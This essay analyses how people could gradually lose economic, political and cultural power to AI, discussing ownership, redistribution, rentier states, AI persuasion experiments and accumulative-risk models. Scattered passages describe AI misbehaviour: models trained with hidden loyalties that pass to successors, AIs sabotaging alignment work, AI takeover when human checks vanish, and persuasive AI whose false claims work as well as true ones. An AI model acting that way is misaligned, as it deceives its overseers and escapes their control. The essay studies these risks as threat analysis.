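Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people. A single AI presents its main danger once, when people find out whether it is aligned, whereas rival AIs could go to war in any year. Suppose humanity had a 65% chance of surviving at the start with ten independent AIs, but each year carried a 1% risk of a war that humanity didn't survive. After about 190 years, humanity's chance of still being alive would be below 10%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, this would take almost 1,900 years. A lasting peace between the AIs would therefore help people more than a few extra allies.

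Good values in each AI wouldn't guarantee peace. In the thought experiment, an aligned AI serves humanity as a whole, but companies and armies will want AIs that serve them. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents loyal to rivals can still fight each other.

The share of aligned AIs might also shrink over time, because AIs that spend nothing on people can put everything into growth, and companies may copy whichever models win. How quickly this matters depends on the cost of looking after people. Suppose two AIs start equally rich, and each grows at a rate proportional to the share of income it reinvests. One reinvests everything and the other spends 5% on people. When the first is 10,000 times as rich as at the start, the second is about 6,300 times as rich (10,000^0.95), so it is still a serious rival. An AI that spent half its income on people would be only 100 times as rich, and much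 easier to defeat. Feeding and housing people would take a tiny part of a vast AI economy, so slower growth alone seems unlikely to defeat the AIs that support them, though a few percent could still decide a close war.

#### Keeping the AIs different

Evans and colleagues want AIs to check one another within institutions. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. But the people in a courtroom also think separately. If the judge, both lawyers and the jury all ran on one model, they could follow the rules perfectly and still all make the same mistake.

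Hammond and colleagues, who include several researchers at Google DeepMind, recommend testing agents together as well as individually. They also suggest using a variety of models, watching for agents that behave too much alike, and introducing updates gradually. A company that updated 1% of its agents first could find a new flaw while the other 99% still worked. But variety can cause problems too, because agents with different training may follow incompatible rules, as the American and Indian drivers did. It would also mean running fewer agents on the cheapest or best model, which most customers would choose.

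## How people could lose economic power gradually

Owners whose AI systems served them honestly would hear about a disaster like Critch's production web in time to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy anyway, even if AI systems follow instructions and none of them wants power. The economic part of their argument rests on five premises:

1. The economy serves people fairly well at present, partly because it needs them. Companies need people to do the work and to buy what they sell.
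2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, including the work of deciding what a company should do.
3. Competition punishes companies that keep people in the loop.
4. As the economy needs people less, they lose influence over it, and it serves them less well.
5. Each loss makes further losses likelier, in politics and culture as well as in the economy, until people can no longer reverse them.

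80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI traders beat human traders, so its rivals buy AI too. Later, a corporate board changes direction against the advice of its AIs, and the share price plummets because the AIs had a far better strategy. Nobody has deceived the board, and it can still legally overrule its AIs, but the company would lose too much value if it did.

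The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people will gradually lose power to AIs. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He expects AIs to be just as divided, especially those in China and America, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is far more likely than worldwide collusion.

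None of the five premises requires a conspiracy, though this would be a good reply to a theory that did. The lone individual does all right partly because other people want something from him. Employers compete for his work, and shops compete for his money. If nobody needed these, he could lose a great deal through neglect alone.

### Wealth without leverage

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 in wages, and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive the other 40. If AI then raises output to 300 while wages stay at 60, the wage share falls from 60% to 20%, even though no worker is poorer.

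Now suppose every worker goes on strike. In the old economy, the machines stand idle, so output falls from 100 to almost nothing and the owners lose their 40. In the new economy, suppose AI produces 240 without human help and people separately produce the other 60. The strike leaves output at 240, more than twice what the old economy produced with everyone at work. The strikers lose their whole income without reducing the owners' income.

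If the AI economy needed a person to approve every shipment, the strike would stop all 300, and the owners would lose 240, six times as much as before. So the wage share is a poor measure of workers' leverage. Their leverage depends more on how much would stop if they walked out and how quickly someone could replace them.

Workers can also lose leverage as customers. If they spend everything they earn and own nothing, a boycott by all of them would threaten 60% of sales in the old economy and 20% in the new one.

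The main concern of *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is that AI which replaces labour gives society less reason to care about humans in general, and makes whoever already has power harder to dislodge. A country could share its income equally and still have this problem if nothing depended on the people who received it. People often hear the concern as a complaint about inequality, and a note at the top of the essay corrects readers who had taken it that way.

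### Whether people would still have work

The usual reason for doubting premise 2, that AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, is comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 20 designs in an hour, and a person can produce 2 reports or a tenth of a design. The AI gives up 5 reports for each design it makes, while the person gives up 20, so the AI should concentrate on designs and leave some reports to people.

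This guarantees that people are worth hiring at some wage, but not that they can live on it. Nobody will pay a person more for two reports than it costs to have an AI write them, which takes the AI 72 seconds. If an hour of the AI's time costs $100, a person who writes two reports an hour can earn at most $2 an hour. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the limit falls to 20 cents.

Amodei accepts the objection only for the short term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he expects comparative advantage to keep humans relevant at first, and even make them more productive, until AI becomes so broadly effective and cheap that the principle no longer helps. Mass unemployment need not follow, since some people may be willing to work for any wage, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out. Those workers would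 have hardly any bargaining power.

#### Bottlenecks

A better objection is that some essential tasks might still need people, whose work would become more valuable as everything else became cheap. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example that a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, and when hammers are plentiful, hands are worth more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. If that remained true, AI could raise wages enormously, and labour's share of income might even increase.

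The formula from the dispute over computing power shows how much depends on this. Let *K* now stand for machines, including AI, and *W* for human work, with both starting at 1. Suppose the number of machines grows a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same, and competition sets wages.

| | People remain a bottleneck (ρ = −0.4) | Machines can replace people (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 3.9 times as large | 25.5 times as large |
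| **Total wages** | 6.8 times as large | 7.0 times as large |
| **Wage share** | Rises from 50% to 86% | Falls from 50% to 14% |
| **Output lost in a general strike** | All of it, as before | 31%, down from 82% |

Workers get almost the same pay rise in both cases, so wage data alone would not be enough to tell the cases apart. In the first, a strike by all workers could still halt the economy, while in the second it would cut output by less than a third.

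Trammell and Patel don't expect the bottleneck to last. They expect the owners' share of income to approach 100% once robots and computers can do everything that people do. High wages could speed this up, because the more a bottleneck costs, the more someone can earn by automating it.

A bottleneck also gives leverage only to the people who work in it. If the economy couldn't run without 50,000 technicians, they could strike very effectively, but the rest of humanity could not. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, which suggests that many people still work in the bottleneck.

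### Owning the machines

Premise 4 is that people lose influence when the economy stops needing them. Tom Davidson, who helped estimate the size of a software intelligence explosion, thinks ownership could prevent this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but expects them to keep owning the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition from ever more copies might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax the income at more than 50%.

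Davidson acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would own much. Everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread widely, but ownership is concentrated. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Ordinary investors also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing AI companies while those companies are private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

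Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They expect the rich to save more and earn more on their savings, which would increase inequality further.

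#### The fate of the aristocracy

In the accounts above, power moves from many people to a few. Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that even those few, the owners of capital, would lose it. When the Industrial Revolution began, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had a minor role at best, and in many countries they lost their power peacefully.

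Millidge thinks landowners lost their position partly because the most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. They could not buy a share of every new venture, and much of the growth came from new ventures. Because they knew much more about farming than about factories, they also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site.

If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, they would have half their original share left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is probably more than half per round. At exactly half, about 6% of their original share would be left after four rounds. The owners could still be getting richer, because the whole economy would be growing so much.

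The analogy is imperfect because the aristocrats lost out to other people. If a human founder becomes rich at the expense of older investors, humanity's share of the economy stays the same. It falls only if AIs can keep money for themselves, and Davidson sees no reason for competition to cause this. An owner who lets an AI make money without supervision can compete just as well as an AI that keeps the proceeds. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy, and wants regulators to keep humans in charge of long-term decisions.

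His point about control is more persuasive, because it doesn't require AIs to own anything. Someone with an index fund owns a tiny share of thousands of companies and influences none of them. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do and have more reason to care about it. AI managers who worked faster and understood more would widen that gap. Income can even be collected in a person's name without that person having any say over it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend the revenue.

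### Sharing the gains

If ownership is too concentrated, governments could tax the gains and share them out. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how much they would need to transfer to keep workers as a group as well off after ten years as they would have been without AI. He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of output.

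His scenario based on Amodei's forecasts is close to the example of 60 out of 300. Output grows by 10% a year, from 100 to 259, but labour's share falls to 22.9%, so wages come to about 59. Without AI, output would have been 122 and wages 73. The 14 that workers lose is only 5.3% of output with AI. US payroll taxes raise about 6% of GDP, so a government could make up much of the loss by cutting them and taxing consumption instead.

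Growth makes this transfer affordable. If labour's share fell to 22.9% while output grew by only the usual 2%, the transfer would have to be 37% of GDP. In Tabarrok's more moderate scenario, growth is 4.1%, labour's share is 51.4%, and both workers and owners gain without any transfer. He also acknowledges that his totals could hide large losses in particular occupations.

Governments would have to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. They propose taxing consumption instead. Trammell and Patel think only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous.

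Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace the workers. Poor countries' governments would also find it harder to redistribute income, because most of the machines might be abroad, where they couldn't tax them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a legal form for AI agents called an A-corp and considers whether it would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps, that governments could direct money to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

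Redistribution therefore looks like a good answer to poverty, at least in rich countries with fast growth, but a weaker answer to premise 4. A worker who loses her savings can go back to work. Someone who lives entirely on transfers has no other income if the government stops the payments, and she can't strike in protest, so she has to rely on her vote to protect them. Whether voting would be enough is a question about political power.

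### AI that serves its owners

According to premise 3, competition puts companies that keep people in the loop at a disadvantage. Davidson doubts that this pressure would be strong enough to disempower the people at the top. A few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies. If their AIs were aligned, these leaders could get truthful advice from them about whether the present course would end badly. If it would, the leaders would have a strong interest in agreeing to change it. Governments can regulate companies, and few states have leading AI companies.

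Davidson guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

Rule by a few people, like rule by a human dictator with AI, would not be a global catastrophe in the strict sense, so Davidson's objection is a serious one. But the billions of people who had lost their influence would take little comfort from that, and he agrees that market forces could concentrate power this way without anyone plotting a coup.

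Honest advice might also not be enough, because an owner might knowingly accept a bargain that makes him rich for life and lets his AIs take over afterwards. Owners who refused such bargains could fall behind those who accepted them. A company's AI may also be loyal to the company, in that it pursues the goals the company rewards, without being loyal to any particular director or shareholder. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues think people at the top of large institutions already serve those institutions more than they control them.

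Davidson tried to construct a version of the argument he would find more convincing. In it, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several competing blocs. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell more of those. People who see the danger are reluctant to use such AIs or start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

Cautious owners' share of capital could take a long time to shrink. If they start with half of all capital and earn 10% a year while the others earn 15%, they still hold about a tenth of it after 50 years. Davidson thinks such a slow decline would give people time to understand the problem and respond. He also doubts that AIs would remain slightly misaligned for decades while millions of them worked on alignment. He thinks they would either help solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which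 would bring back the danger of a takeover.

*Why do we need social singularity?* makes a related objection to premise 5, that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that worsens the loss of influence and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. In the worked example, workers who expect a strike to be useless in ten years have more to gain by striking now, while they can still demand a share of the machines or a legal right to be consulted. They would have to see the loss coming, though, and rising wages might hide it.

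### What the data measure

Most of the evidence so far concerns how widely companies use AI and whom they hire. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that say yes has been rising. The survey counts firms, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements adds as much to the total as a bank that automates its loan decisions. It provides little information about how much human work AI has replaced, and none about who makes the decisions.

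In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative decline of about 13% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. The 13% estimate compares groups of workers, so it doesn't mean that AI had destroyed 13% of those jobs.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't easily train in person. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing exposed jobs that people do at home with equally exposed jobs that they do in an office. If AI is responsible, the gap should appear in both.

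Companies can adopt AI without earning more from it. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only about 39% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit. These figures are self-reported, and "any effect" could be tiny. The rest may not have found AI very useful yet, or their competitors may have adopted it at the same time, so that customers got the benefit as lower prices, which is how premise 3 would work.

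None of these figures measures lost influence. A young graduate who can't find a job has lost some bargaining power, but we can't tell from the Stanford estimate whether workers in general have. In principle, people could keep full control of what companies do even if all three figures rose, and they could lose influence while the figures stayed flat, for example if managers stopped overruling their AI advisers.

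Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing measures of human and AI influence. Some useful ones would be fairly simple:

- how long power stations, ports and payment systems could run if their staff walked out
- how often managers reject an AI's recommendation, and what happens to their companies when they do
- what share of companies' sales goes to households, and what share to other automated companies
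- whether strikes win less in industries that use a lot of AI than in similar industries that don't

The strike data would come closest to measuring what the argument predicts, but a fall in strikes could mean either that workers are content or that they have given up, since workers seldom strike when they know they would lose.

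## How people could lose political power, and whether they could regain it

Workers who can no longer win a strike can still vote, and any plan to share the gains from AI would depend on their votes. But votes matter only if the government respects the result. Governments respect it partly because of law and habit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments also do so because they need the people they govern to provide money, soldiers and officials, but AI could provide all three.

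### What governments need from people

Most governments depend largely on taxing what people earn, so even a ruler who cares nothing for citizens benefits when they are healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies, because their autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government could neglect its schools and lose little revenue.

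Soldiers are a check on political power because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about refusal, provided that the weapons obeyed it. Better surveillance might also let it break up a protest before many people had gathered.

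Officials also use their judgement in smaller ways, as when a clerk overlooks a late form or a prosecutor drops a case that would ruin somebody over a trifle. Automation could remove this kind of mercy along with bribery, and many citizens would welcome the exchange. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says.

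People's usefulness doesn't fully explain their political power. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers and everyone else expects to grow old. But pensioners rely on elections that younger people are still able to defend. We don't know how long habit and law would protect the vote if nobody could defend it.

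### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, are the closest thing to a historical test. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the rulers of these states can use this money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics.

Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy long before it found North Sea oil in 1969 and still is one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a later windfall. But Norway tests only part of the argument, because its government still taxes people heavily and needs them for almost every job.

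An oil state can depend heavily on its people. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off the shah's main source of income, and he fled the country in January 1979. A ruler whose income came from automated data centres and power stations would face no such strike, so AI could weaken citizens more than oil ever has.

The Gulf monarchies suggest that work does not always bring political power. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they cannot vote. Employers can replace them and the state can deport them. Work seems to give people political power only when they are hard to replace and free to organise. Citizens of these countries pay no income tax and receive generous benefits, but have little say in government.

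Oil may also go with autocracy for reasons unrelated to tax. For example, foreign powers have often supported rulers who sold them oil. The comparison therefore supports only the modest claim that governments find it easier to ignore their citizens when they don't need their money. We can't use it to predict what would happen if a government didn't need their labour or obedience either, because no such government has existed.

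### How culture fits in

People also steer society through culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include beliefs, habits, art and news. In their account, ideas compete to spread from person to person. Some spread because they help people, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold and spread it. This has limited the harm ideas could do, because a cult that tells all its members to starve, for example, dies out with them.

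AI systems could keep an idea in circulation without people to hold or spread it. An early and mostly harmless case was "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became part of the text on which developers train later models. People could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting.

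A culture can also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but which are marginal in the states where their people live. People might enjoy wonderful films and AI companions while having very little effect on what their society comes to believe.

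### How the losses could reinforce one another

A loss of human influence over the economy, politics or culture would be less worrying if the other two could help repair it. A government can tax companies, for example, and a free press can expose a corrupt government. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

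A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them. If people then try to protect themselves by making the government more democratic, whoever can sway public opinion gains more power. If they ask the government to regulate what AI may tell people, they give it control over the information they need to judge the government.

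The history of tobacco also partly supports the opposite view, because many governments eventually banned tobacco advertising and restricted smoking despite the industry's money. It took decades, but doctors, journalists and voters who didn't depend on the industry won. Whether they could do the same against AI companies would depend on how many of them still had an income, an audience and sources of information that those companies didn't control.

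### Testing AI persuasion

The best evidence on AI's power over opinion comes from four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first published in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

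The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the proposals. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, long careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
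| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than those who had been coached. Persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing which partners had told them falsehoods.

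In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

#### From one conversation to an election

The effects had largely faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to the charity.

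Suppose a campaign in an election with 30 million voters gets 5% of them to have such a conversation with its AI. If the effects match those in the experiment, the shift in average opinion across the electorate would be about 0.65 points right after the conversations and about 0.1 points several months later. Two hundred human canvassers working full-time for a year could hold the same 1.5 million conversations, and a large campaign could already afford them. Voters' attention is much scarcer than canvassers, because few people will spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign unless somebody pays them.

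People already talk to AI assistants for other reasons. If half the electorate had such a conversation with an assistant they used every day, average opinion would shift by about 6.5 points at first and about 1 point later. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading, but the experiments didn't test this. A shift in agreement also doesn't translate directly into votes. Rival campaigns could use AI too, which might cancel out much of the effect.

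Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all sides had equal access to the models, the companies that supply them could have an advantage, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. The experiments show that AI can replace skilled campaigners in text conversations, but not that anyone can use it to control an electorate.

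### Who would gain the power

When people lose political power, it may pass to AI systems, to the people who direct them, or to no one in particular. Suppose a health ministry always follows its AI's advice, and the AI recommends closing a hospital. If the AI did so to serve its own aims, the AI holds the power. If the company that built it secretly tilted the advice in favour of its own clinics, the company's executives hold it. And nobody is really deciding if the AI is faithfully pursuing a target for cost per patient that ministers set years ago and now feel unable to change, because investors would move their money to a cheaper country.

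The patients lose their hospital in all three cases, but each case would need a different remedy. They could demand another AI in the first and prosecute the executives in the second. In the third, replacing the AI or the minister would change nothing as long as the ministry faced the same pressure.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) thinks the debate has focused too much on AI escaping human control and too little on the people who control it. He explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which AI companies absorb much of the economy, partly because governments exempt them from ordinary rules to compete with other countries. The companies would become powerful enough to punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. The elite would no longer need workers or soldiers, so they would have no selfish reason to pay for public schools or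 a basic income.

Carvalho compares ordinary people to the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, who were superb swordsmen but soon lost their place in society because conscripted peasants with rifles could beat them. In the worst case he describes, the elite see no reason for most other people to exist.

The first part of Carvalho's scenario requires leading AI systems to remain expensive and hard to copy. If many companies could build equally good ones, no single company could force a country to meet its demands. He therefore emphasizes competition policy. But more competition wouldn't make governments need their citizens again, and it would increase the pressure to automate.

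### How a small group could seize a state

Carvalho's elite gain power mainly through the economy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could also use AI to take over a state deliberately. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* explains why AI would make this easier. Large projects now need many people, and the organisers have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. With enough capable AI systems, a few people could do work on that scale without persuading anyone else.

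A group could gain control of military AI in at least three ways:

- **Command.** Developers train the systems to obey a head of state or another official, even when an order breaks the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve a person or group while appearing to work normally. If that model then helps to build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on.
- **Hacking.** A country or company that is far ahead in cyber attacks takes over many systems at once, or disables them while its own forces move.

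The group might not need to control the whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they persuaded other forces not to intervene. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and most powerful people would have good reasons to prevent one because they would lose out if a rival took everything. They would have to discover the plot first, though, and careful testing might not reveal a well-hidden loyalty.

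A successful coup in one country still wouldn't give anyone control of the world. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If a country with a quarter grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would need about 25 years to reach 99% of world income. It would have to keep its advantage all that time, while others tried to copy its technology or stop it.

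A coup carried out with AI differs from both of the main claims about AI catastrophe. In the single-agent claim, an AI acts on its own harmful goals. In a coup, the AI may do exactly what its users want, and the harmful goals are theirs. The many-agent claim doesn't need anyone to plan the outcome, whereas a coup needs plotters, who could use one AI system or thousands.

Solving the technical problem of making AI obedient could make a coup easier. A perfectly obedient AI soldier is safer than a disobedient one in most situations, but much more dangerous when its commander orders it to arrest the parliament. An AI soldier that put the law above its commander's orders would reduce this danger, though someone would have to decide what it does when the law is unclear.

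A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Plotters who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to check what the systems were doing. If the systems had aims of their own, they would already control the weapons.

### Laws, pauses and accords in 2026

The laws, pauses in AI development and voluntary accords of 2026 are evidence, of varying strength, that people still have some control. A company's voluntary pause shows that its managers can still stop their own systems, as OpenAI did with the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, but it doesn't show that voters or governments could force a pause. A voluntary accord is weaker evidence, because a company can sign it when complying is easy and ignore it later.

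A law is stronger evidence if someone enforces it against a company that would rather not comply, because a law that every company already obeys may only require what they wanted to do anyway. The most convincing case would be a company that withdrew a very profitable system because of a court order while its competitors kept theirs.

Rules about how companies test and release models also mainly address takeover and misuse. A government could enforce them perfectly while automating its own army and tax office. To assess gradual disempowerment, we would need to know whether citizens can change how the state itself uses AI.

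### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Even if people still have control in 2026, they could lose it through one sudden, enormous failure, or through many smaller ones that leave society too weak to survive another shock. Kasirzadeh calls these the decisive and accumulative hypotheses.

She compares the two by treating the world as a network of connected systems, chiefly the economy, politics and the military. In the decisive case, one superintelligent AI disturbs the whole network. Each resource it gains makes the next easier to get, and nothing pushes back strongly enough to stop it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb a few parts of the network, and the damage spreads in four stages:

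1. Something small goes wrong, such as a fault in one AI model.
2. The effects reach other systems that depend on it.
3. They combine with other problems and grow. A government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, for instance, which causes more unrest.
4. The network passes a threshold, after which even a modest shock can bring it down.

Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and the United States and China have split the world economy between them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

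#### Is the collapse permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This explains why a collapse might reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the worst disruption of the pandemic. To qualify as a global catastrophe, her scenario also needs something like a war that kills nearly everybody or a regime that nobody can remove.

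The scenario's trigger also makes it hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed, because an attack that blacks out three continents would be a disaster in a healthy society too. A better illustration would use an attack that society could have survived in 2025 and show why it no longer could in 2040.

Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that her hypothesis is too complicated to use for prediction. She thinks the complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor how problems interact. That is reasonable advice for regulators, but the hypothesis is hard to test until someone can measure resilience, because almost any bad news could count as another small disruption. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which early warning signs would show that a threshold is close.

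### Does slow change leave time to correct it?

Optimists reply that a slow loss of power gives people years to notice and respond. A simple invented model shows when this is true. Suppose a society's ability to govern itself stands at 100 points. Each year, AI reduces it by 6 points and people restore 6% of whatever is left, because repairing institutions takes working institutions. At 100, the damage and repair balance.

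Now a crisis lowers it to 95. Repairs add only 5.7 points, so it loses 0.3 in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice. It falls to 91 after ten years, is below 50 after forty, and reaches zero soon after fifty. An extra 0.3 points of repair in the first year would have stopped the decline. After forty years, stopping it would take an extra 3.1 points a year, more than all the repair people can still manage.

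If people could repair 6 points a year no matter how bad things were, the society would stay at 95. So the disagreement is largely about whether losing power also weakens people's ability to win it back. The optimists are right that the model society has decades to act, but acting is easy only at the start, when there are the fewest signs of a problem.

#### Steps that each look harmless

People may also fail to act because every step looks sensible. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. The principle works poorly when the danger comes from many decisions together. If a government rejected any AI project with more than a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, a hundred projects with a 0.05% chance each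 would all pass. Together they would carry a risk of almost 5%, assuming the risks are independent.

The government could judge all hundred projects as a group, but the principle doesn't require this. Each project also has its own benefits, such as shorter hospital waiting lists, so its supporters will want it judged separately.

Vredenburgh doubts that a serious accident will alert people to accumulative risks in time, as some people hope, and compares these risks to a financial crisis. For decades banks held less and less cash. When one ran short, it could borrow from the others, so these small failures caused little alarm and led to no stricter rules. The system seemed robust until so little cash was left that the banks couldn't rescue one another.

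People may also expect the losses to fall on others. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job. Both answers could be right, because changing a quarter of all jobs would be a major impact. But people who expect to be spared have less reason to organise while they still have the power to.

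#### Why past losses were temporary

Many countries have lost their democracy and recovered it, which is some reason to think people could regain power from AI systems. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after the death of Francisco Franco, who had ruled it for decades. But recovery might be harder if AI systems ran the state because, unlike dictators, they might not grow old or need soldiers and officials who may change sides.

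People could also lose the skills they would need to take over again. Carvalho expects that competition with AI may discourage people from learning difficult work and leave them fewer human experts to learn from. A country might then keep the legal right to switch off its AI systems but have nobody who could run the hospitals afterwards.

### How to tell that a loss has become irreversible

A loss of influence is reversible if people who wanted to undo it could still do so before it caused permanent harm. It isn't enough to ask whether they have the legal right. These signs would help to show whether they have the practical ability:

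| What to check | People can probably still change course | They probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedience** | Illegal orders need thousands of people to carry them out, and some refuse | A few people can have machines do it |
| **Revenue** | The government would soon run out of money if citizens stopped working | It would hardly notice |
| **Skills** | Staff can run courts, tax offices and power grids without AI | Nobody who knows how is left |
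| **Elections** | A new government can change how the state uses AI | AI policy stays the same even when most voters reject it |
| **Information** | People can check a claim using independent sources | Every source relies on the same few models |
| **Enforcement** | Courts can make a company withdraw a profitable system | Companies and agencies ignore the courts |

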